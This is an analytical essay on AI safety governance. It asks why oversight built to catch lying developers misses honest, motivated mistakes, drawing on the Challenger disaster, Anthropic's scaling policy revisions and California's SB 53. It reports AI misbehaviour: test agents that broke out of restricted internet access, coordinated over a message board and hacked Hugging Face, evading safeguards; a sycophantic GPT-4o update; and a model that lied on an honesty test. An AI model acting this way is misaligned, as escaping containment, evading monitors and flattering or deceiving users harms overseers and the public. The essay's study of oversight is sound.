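There is better evidence of pressure to finish on time than of having too much to do. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the Times that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. They spoke anonymously, but the reporters had seen the messages.

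The emails complicate all three explanations. They show that a general warning reached the top of the company, but it was about monitoring rather than the message board, so Stuckey's statement can still be true. They also make it less certain that the error was honest. The executives may have agreed that the monitoring was inadequate and knowingly taken the risk, or the deadline may have led them, through motivated reasoning, to think the warning was overstated. Their reply would probably have read the same in either case.

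### What the published record leaves open

The record shows that someone at OpenAI had seen the warnings, so a failure to pass on information cannot fully explain why the company carried on. Simple ignorance of the rules is also unlikely in May, because OpenAI says that the team observed internet access that it had disallowed.

It cannot show why the on-call staff gave the advice they did on 27 June. They may have believed that the agents were contained, had too little time to look further, or thought that stopping a research run was not their decision. OpenAI does not even say whom they advised. That person, if there was one, may have known as much as they did. Several internal records would help to separate the explanations:

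| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The May team's messages | Whether the team thought the activity harmless, and whether it told anyone |
| The alert log for 27 June | What the on-call staff believed, how long they looked and who received their advice |
| Staff rotas and alert counts | Whether responders had more alerts than they could examine properly |
| Notes from the response of 5 to 7 July | What leaders thought had happened, who approved the restart and on what evidence |

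The notes from July would be especially useful. Stuckey wrote that the investigators' theory at the time was "wildly different from what we know now", but he did not say what it was. Repairing the software flaw and restarting would have been sensible if they thought one test had happened to exploit it, but would be much harder to defend if they knew that many agents had worked together to do so.

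Outside investigators have not filled this gap. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI restricted them to a period that began after the sighting in May (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Prosecutors may find out more. Fifteen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena. The August account may also leave out some of what the agents did. On 9 September, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited new evidence that the agents had gone further to evade safeguards than the company had disclosed.

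### OpenAI's verdict and its critics

OpenAI published two versions of its verdict on the same day. In the technical report, it writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it writes that they "should have", accepting that it ought to have responded earlier and not only that it could have. It also concedes there that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident.

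News organisations were blunter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, which goes a little beyond the evidence. A team had seen the internet access, but OpenAI has not said how much that team understood or whether any decision-maker heard of it.

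OpenAI's appeal to hindsight has some force. The alert of 27 June stands out now because of what followed, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts came to nothing. But hindsight is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Challenger launch. OpenAI's team only had to notice that agents were already breaking the rules, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to predict how a rubber ring would behave in the cold.

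The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a broader criticism in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. He argues that OpenAI sees the problem as "mostly prosaic", meaning ordinary faults that better engineering can fix. He approves of much of the company's plan, including wider monitoring and new rules for escalation, but complains that its report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. He is most alarmed that staff saw the message board more than once and did not treat it as a serious problem. He suspects that they judged the activity by the harm it had done so far, when they should have taken it as a sign that something was fundamentally wrong. NASA's managers made a similar mistake about the foam strikes.

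OpenAI treated at least part of the incident as serious. It called the break-in a "warning shot", paused part of the training of its latest models, and was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind in late August. Mowshowitz has a stronger case when he criticises the company's account of the causes. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

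Much of this was known in advance. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. The ExploitGym paper had said that some of the benchmark's tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from those 198. Staff had seen the message board in May and June. An outsider reviewing the restart could have asked what a persistent agent would do when given a task it could not solve.

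In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. In October, a former OpenAI safety employee blamed the company's safety culture, which they called broken, and not just a chance combination of events (Morales, 2026, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*).

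## What happens when companies judge the danger of their own models?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

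### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. It scored the new version on sets of test questions, ran safety evaluations, and had experienced staff talk to the model at length. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the responses of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The scores generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the staff who tested the model worried about a change in tone and style, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

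The update had good results, but the company had to decide whether to hold it back because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked, because people often enjoy flattery and may like a model that flatters them too much. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests measured the same kind of ratings, so OpenAI took users' approval as a sign that the training had gone well, even though it had trained the model partly to win that approval.

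Nothing in the account suggests that anyone hid a result. An auditor who checked the test results would have confirmed that they were good. The auditor would have learned more by asking whether the A/B test could reveal that the model had become too flattering, since the results would probably have looked much the same either way.

The testers had a concern that they could not quantify, as Roger Boisjoly did on the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of such concerns, even when the A/B results look good. That would change the burden of proof, if the company keeps its promise when a release matters more.

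OpenAI also found out quickly that it was wrong. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the old version on Monday. A company that wrongly decides its model can't help someone make a biological weapon is unlikely to learn of the mistake that quickly.

### How a threshold puts a price on a finding

OpenAI had no written rule for how much unease should stop the GPT-4o update. For catastrophic risks, developers have tried to settle such questions in advance through their safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model ability. Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model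 reached the next level.

How much a model could help someone develop a weapon is a scientific question, and the answer may be "somewhat" or "we can't tell". But the policy required a decision on whether the model had crossed the threshold. An answer that had previously mattered mostly to researchers could then determine whether the company was allowed to release its product.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewriting of its policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes what the next thresholds would have required. One covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another covered models that could dramatically speed up AI research. People generally understood the policy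 to mean that, at these thresholds, Anthropic would have to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would have those abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

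Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to find that the safeguards were on track. Finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought it would have done the public little good, since other companies would have carried on. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When a reader took his account as evidence that the company could not govern itself, he replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives.

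The pressure was probably real. Employees seldom volunteer that their company's safety assessments were under pressure, although Karnofsky had a reason to emphasize it, since it was one of his main arguments for changing the policy. His reassurance about the outcome is harder to rely on. Motivated reasoning feels objective to the person doing it, so a sincere insider would probably give the same reassurance whether or not the pressure had affected the result. If the problem were motivated reasoning and not deception, one would also expect psychological pressure without an order from above.

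Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high. Competent people can then defend either judgment. He expects Anthropic to spend a long time in this zone, but its old policy was written as if evidence would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous.

Anthropic once made an expensive decision within that zone. In May 2025 it adopted stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The policy had worked as intended, in that doubt led to more caution. But the ASL-3 safeguards were difficult but achievable, and Anthropic could keep selling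 its model once they were in place. The case therefore shows that the company would accept an expensive finding, but it doesn't show that the company would accept one that might stop its work for years.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3 drops the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fall short. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding security standards into the second group. Anthropic's main argument, in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

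The old commitment may itself have come from sincere overconfidence. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic, recalls telling Anthropic employees that no company could soon make itself secure against state-backed hackers. He says almost all of them dismissed this, and many told him to defer to the company's security experts. These are one person's memories of private conversations, but Karnofsky now agrees that the goal was out of reach on the expected timescale. He says he already believed this when he helped to promote such policies, but had assumed that companies would object to anything they could not achieve.

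Version 3 also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. For each threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Karnofsky argues that it will be easier to be honest in such a report because its purpose is to describe the risk, whatever it is, and a bad result no longer brings an automatic penalty. He also found that an earlier public report on the ASL-3 safeguards turned out to be useful when colleagues proposed weakening one, because people pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

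Anthropic's own staff write the reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the board, must also approve a report, but only if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Some of the old incentive therefore remains, because a finding that the risk is simply low needs fewer approvals.

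Anthropic's policy requires an outside organisation to review a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. A reviewer sees an almost complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes its criticisms, including any disagreement with the company's main claims. Anthropic has already sought reviews that the policy did not require.

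These rules give reviewers independence once a review begins, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes a review compulsory. The reviewers receive the report around the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it. A guaranteed review would probably improve the first draft more than a possible one, because accountability helps most when people expect it.

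### Do flexible rules leave more room for motivated reasoning?

The commenter aysja made the most direct reply to Karnofsky. Anthropic had found that the threat of a pause put pressure on its risk assessments, and removed the threat in response. But aysja argued that the tension between safety and commercial success remains and will grow as models improve. Without the commitment to pause, the company is also free to release a model it knows is dangerous. If risk is too hard to measure for fixed limits to work, aysja saw that as a reason for more caution.

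Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), sees the new policy as a list of intentions, with Anthropic now relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He credits the company for admitting this and suspects that it was mostly deciding that way already. He also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who warned in TIME magazine that without thresholds that could halt development, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that set off alarms. NASA's tolerance of O-ring damage grew in much the same way.

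Karnofsky calls it fair "as far as it goes" to worry that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he argues that rigid rules also cause problems when nobody can predict what will be useful. A company may put its effort into meeting the letter of an outdated commitment, or staff may come to resent safety work that seems pointless. He would rather have outsiders compare companies' reports than the wording of their promises.

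Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, were at first troubled that Anthropic's new policy dropped the promise to pause. As they studied the policy, they came to think it better for Anthropic to be honest than to retain a promise it probably would not have honoured. They also note that even the old policy had an escape clause for cases where a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. But they conclude that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

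The two sides are partly worried about different things. Karnofsky wants Anthropic to form accurate beliefs about its models, and aysja wants it to be unable to act on bad ones. If the company published an honest account of a serious danger and then released the model anyway, Version 3 could meet Karnofsky's standard but not aysja's.

How much more accurate the beliefs will become is also uncertain. A compulsory pause was the largest penalty for an unwelcome finding but not the only one. A report that a new model was dangerous would still alarm customers and regulators, and the people who wrote it would still want their company to do well. If Karnofsky is right about the effect of the old policy, Anthropic's reports should now contain more unwelcome findings than its earlier assessments did. Outsiders can check whether they do, although more capable models should also lead to more such findings.

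### Asking the staff

The judgements that worried Karnofsky increasingly depended on opinion. Before version 3, a model reached Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic tested for this with programming and machine-learning tasks, such as training a small language model or writing a compiler, and also asked its own staff.

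The staff survey began as one piece of evidence among many. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the two models' abilities and risks, lists an "internal model use survey" after two sets of automated tests. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 does the same. But by February 2026, the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so well on most of the tests that they could no longer show whether it was below the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of part of Anthropic's first risk report, found that the company's conclusion now rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

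The argument depended on whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, either already or within about three months if Anthropic modestly improved the tools around it. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily do so, and therefore argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research of any kind was very low.

Asking researchers was sensible because they used the model in their work and knew what a junior colleague does, including the parts that no benchmark measures. But 16 people is a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 percent of the time.

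The main problem is that the respondents worked for the company whose product they were judging, and a larger sample would not solve it. If they all shared a mistaken belief about the model, asking 1,600 of them would only have measured that belief more precisely. They could also have known that a "yes" would create extra obligations for their employer. And a researcher's view of what a model could do in three months, with better tools, is a forecast rather than something they have observed.

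A company can also introduce bias when it follows up on the answers. Suppose 4 of 16 employees answer that a model has crossed a threshold, 12 answer that it has not, and a quarter of each group misread the question. If the company goes back only to the 4 whose answers are alarming, 1 of them changes their answer, and the number who think the model has crossed the threshold falls to 3. If it goes back to everyone, 3 of the other 12 also change their answers, and the number rises to 6. Even when the company goes back only to the 4, the change it prompts corrects a genuine misunderstanding. This is the uneven scrutiny that Kunda described, so an outsider should ask to see the original answers and find out who was asked to reconsider.

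The testers in the GPT-4o case reported a problem when the convenient answer was that there was none. Opinions that go against a company's interest are better evidence than opinions that support it, even when the same people hold them, so the case doesn't show that companies should trust all of their staff's impressions more. If several employees said in a survey that a model had crossed a threshold, that would be a strong reason to investigate, but if nobody said so, that would be only a weak reason to stop investigating.

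Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page on 10 February that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. Writing the reports either way was probably the best available response, because less then depended on an uncertain judgment about the threshold.

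Two weeks later, version 3 removed the entry-level threshold altogether. Anthropic has revised its replacement twice since then.

| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Upper level: it can dramatically speed up the scaling of AI |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
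| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI's help made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be |

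Anthropic's reason for the July change is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI's help is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. That argument is reasonable, but the change also makes the threshold harder to cross, and crossing it is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. An overseer could want someone outside the company to approve such revisions without believing that anyone intended this effect.

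### Disputed readings of the rules

Someone has to interpret a rule even when its wording stays the same. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) describes several cases in which a company read its own framework in a way that allowed a release. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies.

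In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

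On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards apply only to models with an ability that the company cannot measure well, so poor measurement becomes a reason not to apply them. From October 2024, the old version of Anthropic's policy required a positive argument that a model was well below each threshold, so the same uncertainty would have been a reason for caution.

The second case concerns Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. After an update on 12 February 2026, Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the standard Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied.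 Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, but the timing alone does not prove it.

An earlier dispute involved xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a programming model that, by Gallagher's account, lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to programming models.

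All three readings favoured release. This is weak evidence under the one-sidedness test, which compares a run of errors with what chance would produce, because if each reading had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have favoured the company one time in eight. The comparison is also unfair to the companies, because the Midas Project looks for broken commitments. If Google had read an unclear sentence strictly and delayed a product by a month, no watchdog would have had a reason to write about it. The companies' replies also come from Gallagher's article, and the companies might have put their case more strongly themselves.

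Some known decisions were inconvenient for the companies that made them. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that it needed them. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High", and a lower rating would have avoided the dispute about safeguards.

A less selective record comes from Anthropic. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. That judgment is not suspicious in itself, because most small lapses in procedure are harmless. But Anthropic also doubled the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse tests. Another set of evaluations had not been designed to show the required safety margin between a model's tested ability and the next threshold, and Anthropic dropped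 the requirement for a fixed margin. In both cases it missed its own standard and then relaxed it. Its reasons may well have been good, but NASA also had reasons each time it accepted more erosion.

Even a complete record of one-sided decisions would not show whether a company was interpreting its rules dishonestly. Google's first reply was deceptive if its spokesperson knew that Deep Think was running on a new model, but not if the spokesperson had been told it was a version of Gemini 3 Pro and the engineers sincerely thought of it that way. OpenAI may have meant all along to require both abilities, or its staff may have become convinced of this only when the other interpretation threatened a release. Drafts and messages from when the company wrote the framework would help settle that. A dated log of every interpretation of an unclear rule, including the strict ones, would also help, because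 an outsider could count how often the company had decided against its own interests.

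## Why do checks designed for liars miss honest mistakes?

Checks against deception expose or deter people who know they are hiding something. Investigators, for example, usually catch a dishonest company by finding a gap between what it says and what it knows. A sincerely overconfident developer has no such gap, so catching its mistake requires a check against honest error, which tests a belief that its holders think is true.

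A check against deception can even do some harm when it finds nothing. Finding no lies is good evidence that a company is honest, but customers and officials may take it as evidence that the model is safe.

### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To catch a liar, the state's lawyers can compare a public statement with the company's internal test results and messages. If everyone at the company believes the statement, the lawyers will find staff saying the same thing in their messages, which would help the company claim the law's good-faith exemption.

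Legislators added that exemption to meet opposition to the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Losing the audits probably mattered most for catching honest mistakes, since an auditor could have questioned a belief that the company sincerely held.

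Without the exemption, the state could punish honest mistakes, but that would prevent few of them, and companies might say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the clause already gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. They can't stay completely silent, because the law requires them to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. But it doesn't require frank accounts like the one Karnofsky volunteered about the pressure on Anthropic's assessments, and outsiders looking for honest mistakes learn a lot from such accounts.

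Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but how well it deters the company also depends on what the company believes about the risk. Suppose a release is worth $50 million to a developer and a disaster would cost it $10 billion. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent expects to pay an average of $200 million, so it holds the model back, while one that sincerely puts the chance at 0.01 percent expects to pay $1 million and releases the same model. With these figures, liability deters only developers that put the chance above 0.5 percent.

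Raising the penalty is a poor remedy. Liability would have to exceed $500 billion to deter the overconfident developer, and few companies could pay that. Such a penalty would also stop a careful developer whose model really carried a 0.02 percent risk. If a disaster caused $10 billion in harm, the average harm from that release would be only $2 million.

Liability gives a developer a reason to pay for a test of its risk estimate only if it suspects that the estimate might be wrong. Suppose the overconfident developer admits a 5 percent chance that the true risk is 2 percent. Its expected loss rises to about $11 million, so it would still release the model if it couldn't find out more. But it would pay up to $7.5 million for a test that settled the question, because the test has a 1 in 20 chance of saving it a net $150 million.

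Compulsory insurance would add a risk estimate from outside the developer. An insurer that put the risk at 2 percent would charge at least $200 million to cover the disaster, and that price would stop the release whatever the developer believed. But the insurer would need a better estimate than the developer's, and it has few past AI disasters to learn from. Some insurers would rather not cover such risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

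### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 also protects employees who report a danger and whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk.

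SB 53's second ground protects employees who report a danger, even if nobody has deceived anyone. California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, but a company that is honestly mistaken about its model may not have broken any law.

Whistleblower protection helps only if someone sees the danger. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, all of which start with a person who already thinks something is wrong. If everyone at the company believes that the model is safe, whistleblower protection yields no reports, and an official could easily mistake the lack of reports for evidence of safety.

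Real companies are seldom unanimous. Some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed about the O-rings, and two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models. In such cases, whistleblower protection can help dissenters take their concerns beyond managers who sincerely disagree. It works best when the dissenter is confident, because an engineer who cannot quantify a concern, as Roger Boisjoly could not, might doubt that it counts as "specific and substantial".

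Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, which suits people with vague worries. But their reports go to the company whose judgement they are questioning.

The law's definition of a protected employee also leaves gaps. Someone who maintains servers might be the first to notice agents leaving each other notes, but have no formal responsibility for risk. Legislators removed contractors from the protection. When the Attorney General does receive a tip, the company's experts may sincerely disagree with it, so the state needs its own experts to determine who is right.

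### Documents, inspections and records

Document verification means checking that the evidence behind a claim exists and matches it. This can catch a company that invented a result or left out a bad one, but at a sincere company the evidence already matches the claim. NASA's records of O-ring damage were largely accurate, so an auditor who only verified them would have found little to report. The records showed the effect of cold only when the Rogers Commission used them to ask a new question.

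A sincere company's documents are very useful to an auditor willing to reanalyse them, because the auditor can trust the data without trusting the conclusion. SB 53 helps a little by requiring companies to keep the unredacted information for five years when they redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security.

Surprise inspections catch things that people would hide if they had notice. People who see nothing wrong have no reason to hide anything, so an inspector would see much the same on an announced visit. An inspector could have found the OpenAI agents' message board in June 2026 whether or not the visit was announced, but would have needed to compare what the agents were doing with the written rules. Regular visits would probably help more than surprise visits, because they would give the inspector more chances to see practice drift from the rules.

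Tamper-proof records prevent people from secretly changing past entries. In a common design, each log entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry also changes the codes that follow, and an outsider who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change. This would expose a company that deleted a warning after an accident. A sincere company has no wish to delete anything, so the check detects nothing and the mistake stays in the log. The log also holds only what someone decided to record. If the company's test measured the wrong ability, the log will accurately record that test but contain no results for the ability that mattered.

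Records are more useful for catching honest mistakes if they include dated predictions, because an outsider can then test whether the errors are one-sided. Dated notes also protect the company from unfair judgment in hindsight, because they show what its staff knew and how serious each warning looked at the time.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to read the records. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI had not released logs the office had requested after the July incidents. OpenAI had instead pointed to material that included its own blog post, a conference presentation and the research by METR and Redwood Research. Honest reports of that kind can still repeat a mistaken interpretation of the logs.

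### More signatures from the same culture

An overseer who worries about deception may ask for more people to approve a release. This makes lying harder, because everyone who signs must either join the lie or be fooled by it. It does much less to stop an honest mistake, because people who think alike will sign without pressure.

Some simple mathematics shows how little the extra signatures can add. Suppose that n reviewers each estimate a risk and the overseer takes the average. Each reviewer's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always make the same error. The variance of the average is then

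σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

We can split each reviewer's error into a part that all the reviewers share, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging across n reviewers divides the variance of the individual parts by n, because they tend to cancel out, but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged.

The table gives the number of fully independent reviewers who would do as well as each group. The correlations are illustrative.

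| Size of group | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.88 | 1.23 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 | 1.25 |

If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of sixteen colleagues' estimates is only slightly more accurate than one reviewer's estimate. If each colleague's error has variance σ², the average has an error variance of 0.8125σ², and adding a seventeenth colleague reduces it only to 0.8118σ². If the seventeenth reviewer is instead an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's, and the overseer gives the outsider's estimate the same weight as the group's average, the variance falls to 0.45σ². Even a less expert outsider, with twice the variance of a colleague, would reduce it to 0.70σ². But if the first outsider gets only one vote in seventeen, the variance falls only to 0.72σ², so overseers need to decide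 how much weight to give an outside opinion as well as whether to seek one.

The formula also leaves out any error that everyone makes in the same predictable direction. If motivated reasoning leads the whole group to underestimate a risk by half, the average will be too low by half however many people contribute.

Companies often give each reviewer a veto instead of averaging their opinions. Vetoes help more, because one dissenter can stop a release, but a shared assumption limits them too. Suppose each reviewer misses a dangerous flaw 10 times in 100. If four reviewers' errors are independent, all four will miss it once in 10,000 times. But if 8 of each reviewer's 10 misses come from an assumption that all four share, they will all miss it about 8 times in 100, and a fifth reviewer who shares the assumption will hardly change that.

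### Does designing for the worst company cover the honest one?

An overseer can't easily tell which companies are sincere, so it may seem sensible to design every check for a determined liar. On this view, a system that can catch someone who hides the evidence should easily catch someone who hands it over.

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose partly follow this logic. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At the second level, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more non-public information and a broader view of the organisation, and rely less on the company's word. At the two highest levels, they assume even less.

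The argument holds well for direct access to data. Suppose a developer tests its model with poor tools and reports that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack. An auditor who can run the model with better tools will discover the ability, whether the developer chose the poor tools to hide it or thought they were adequate. Full access to logs and training records has the same advantage, because the auditor doesn't have to start from the developer's conclusion.

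Limiting auditors' access also does the same damage whatever the motive. Senator Blumenthal's office raised the possibility that OpenAI had limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for choosing the dates that METR and Redwood Research could examine, but the two groups would have missed the same events if it had chosen those dates to hide something.

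Auditors who use their access only to look for lies can miss honest mistakes. They could confirm that the data are genuine, that the company ran the tests it described and that it left nothing out. That would rule out deception, but the company could still believe something false. To catch the mistake, auditors would also have to ask whether the tests were the right ones and whether the results support the conclusion.

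Brundage and colleagues do ask auditors for some of this. They want auditors to choose their own measures of risk, examine how the company makes safety decisions, and state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when an assumption stops being true. An auditor could do all of this at a company it trusted completely, which makes these parts of the proposal especially useful now, when nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels. Skilled auditors are also scarce, and proving that a log is authentic leaves them less time to work out what it means.

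### What suspicion costs

Investigators who suspect fraud don't expect much help from the people involved, but those looking for an honest mistake need it, because the best clue may be a half-formed doubt that nobody wrote down. People are less likely to mention such doubts if doing so could get them or their colleagues into trouble.

There is some evidence of this from hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected better-run teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded error rates. She suspected that their staff were no more careless, but were more willing to talk about errors. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and ranked them by how open they were about mistakes.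 The ranking closely matched the recorded rates, with the most open units recording the most errors.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody could count undetected errors, so the open units may really have made more errors. The assistant's ranking makes Edmondson's explanation more likely. If she is right, a developer that reports many problems may be safer than one that reports few, and an overseer that punished every reported problem could discourage reporting without reducing the number of problems.

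American aviation regulators gave up some of their power to punish so they would hear about honest mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines' pilots.

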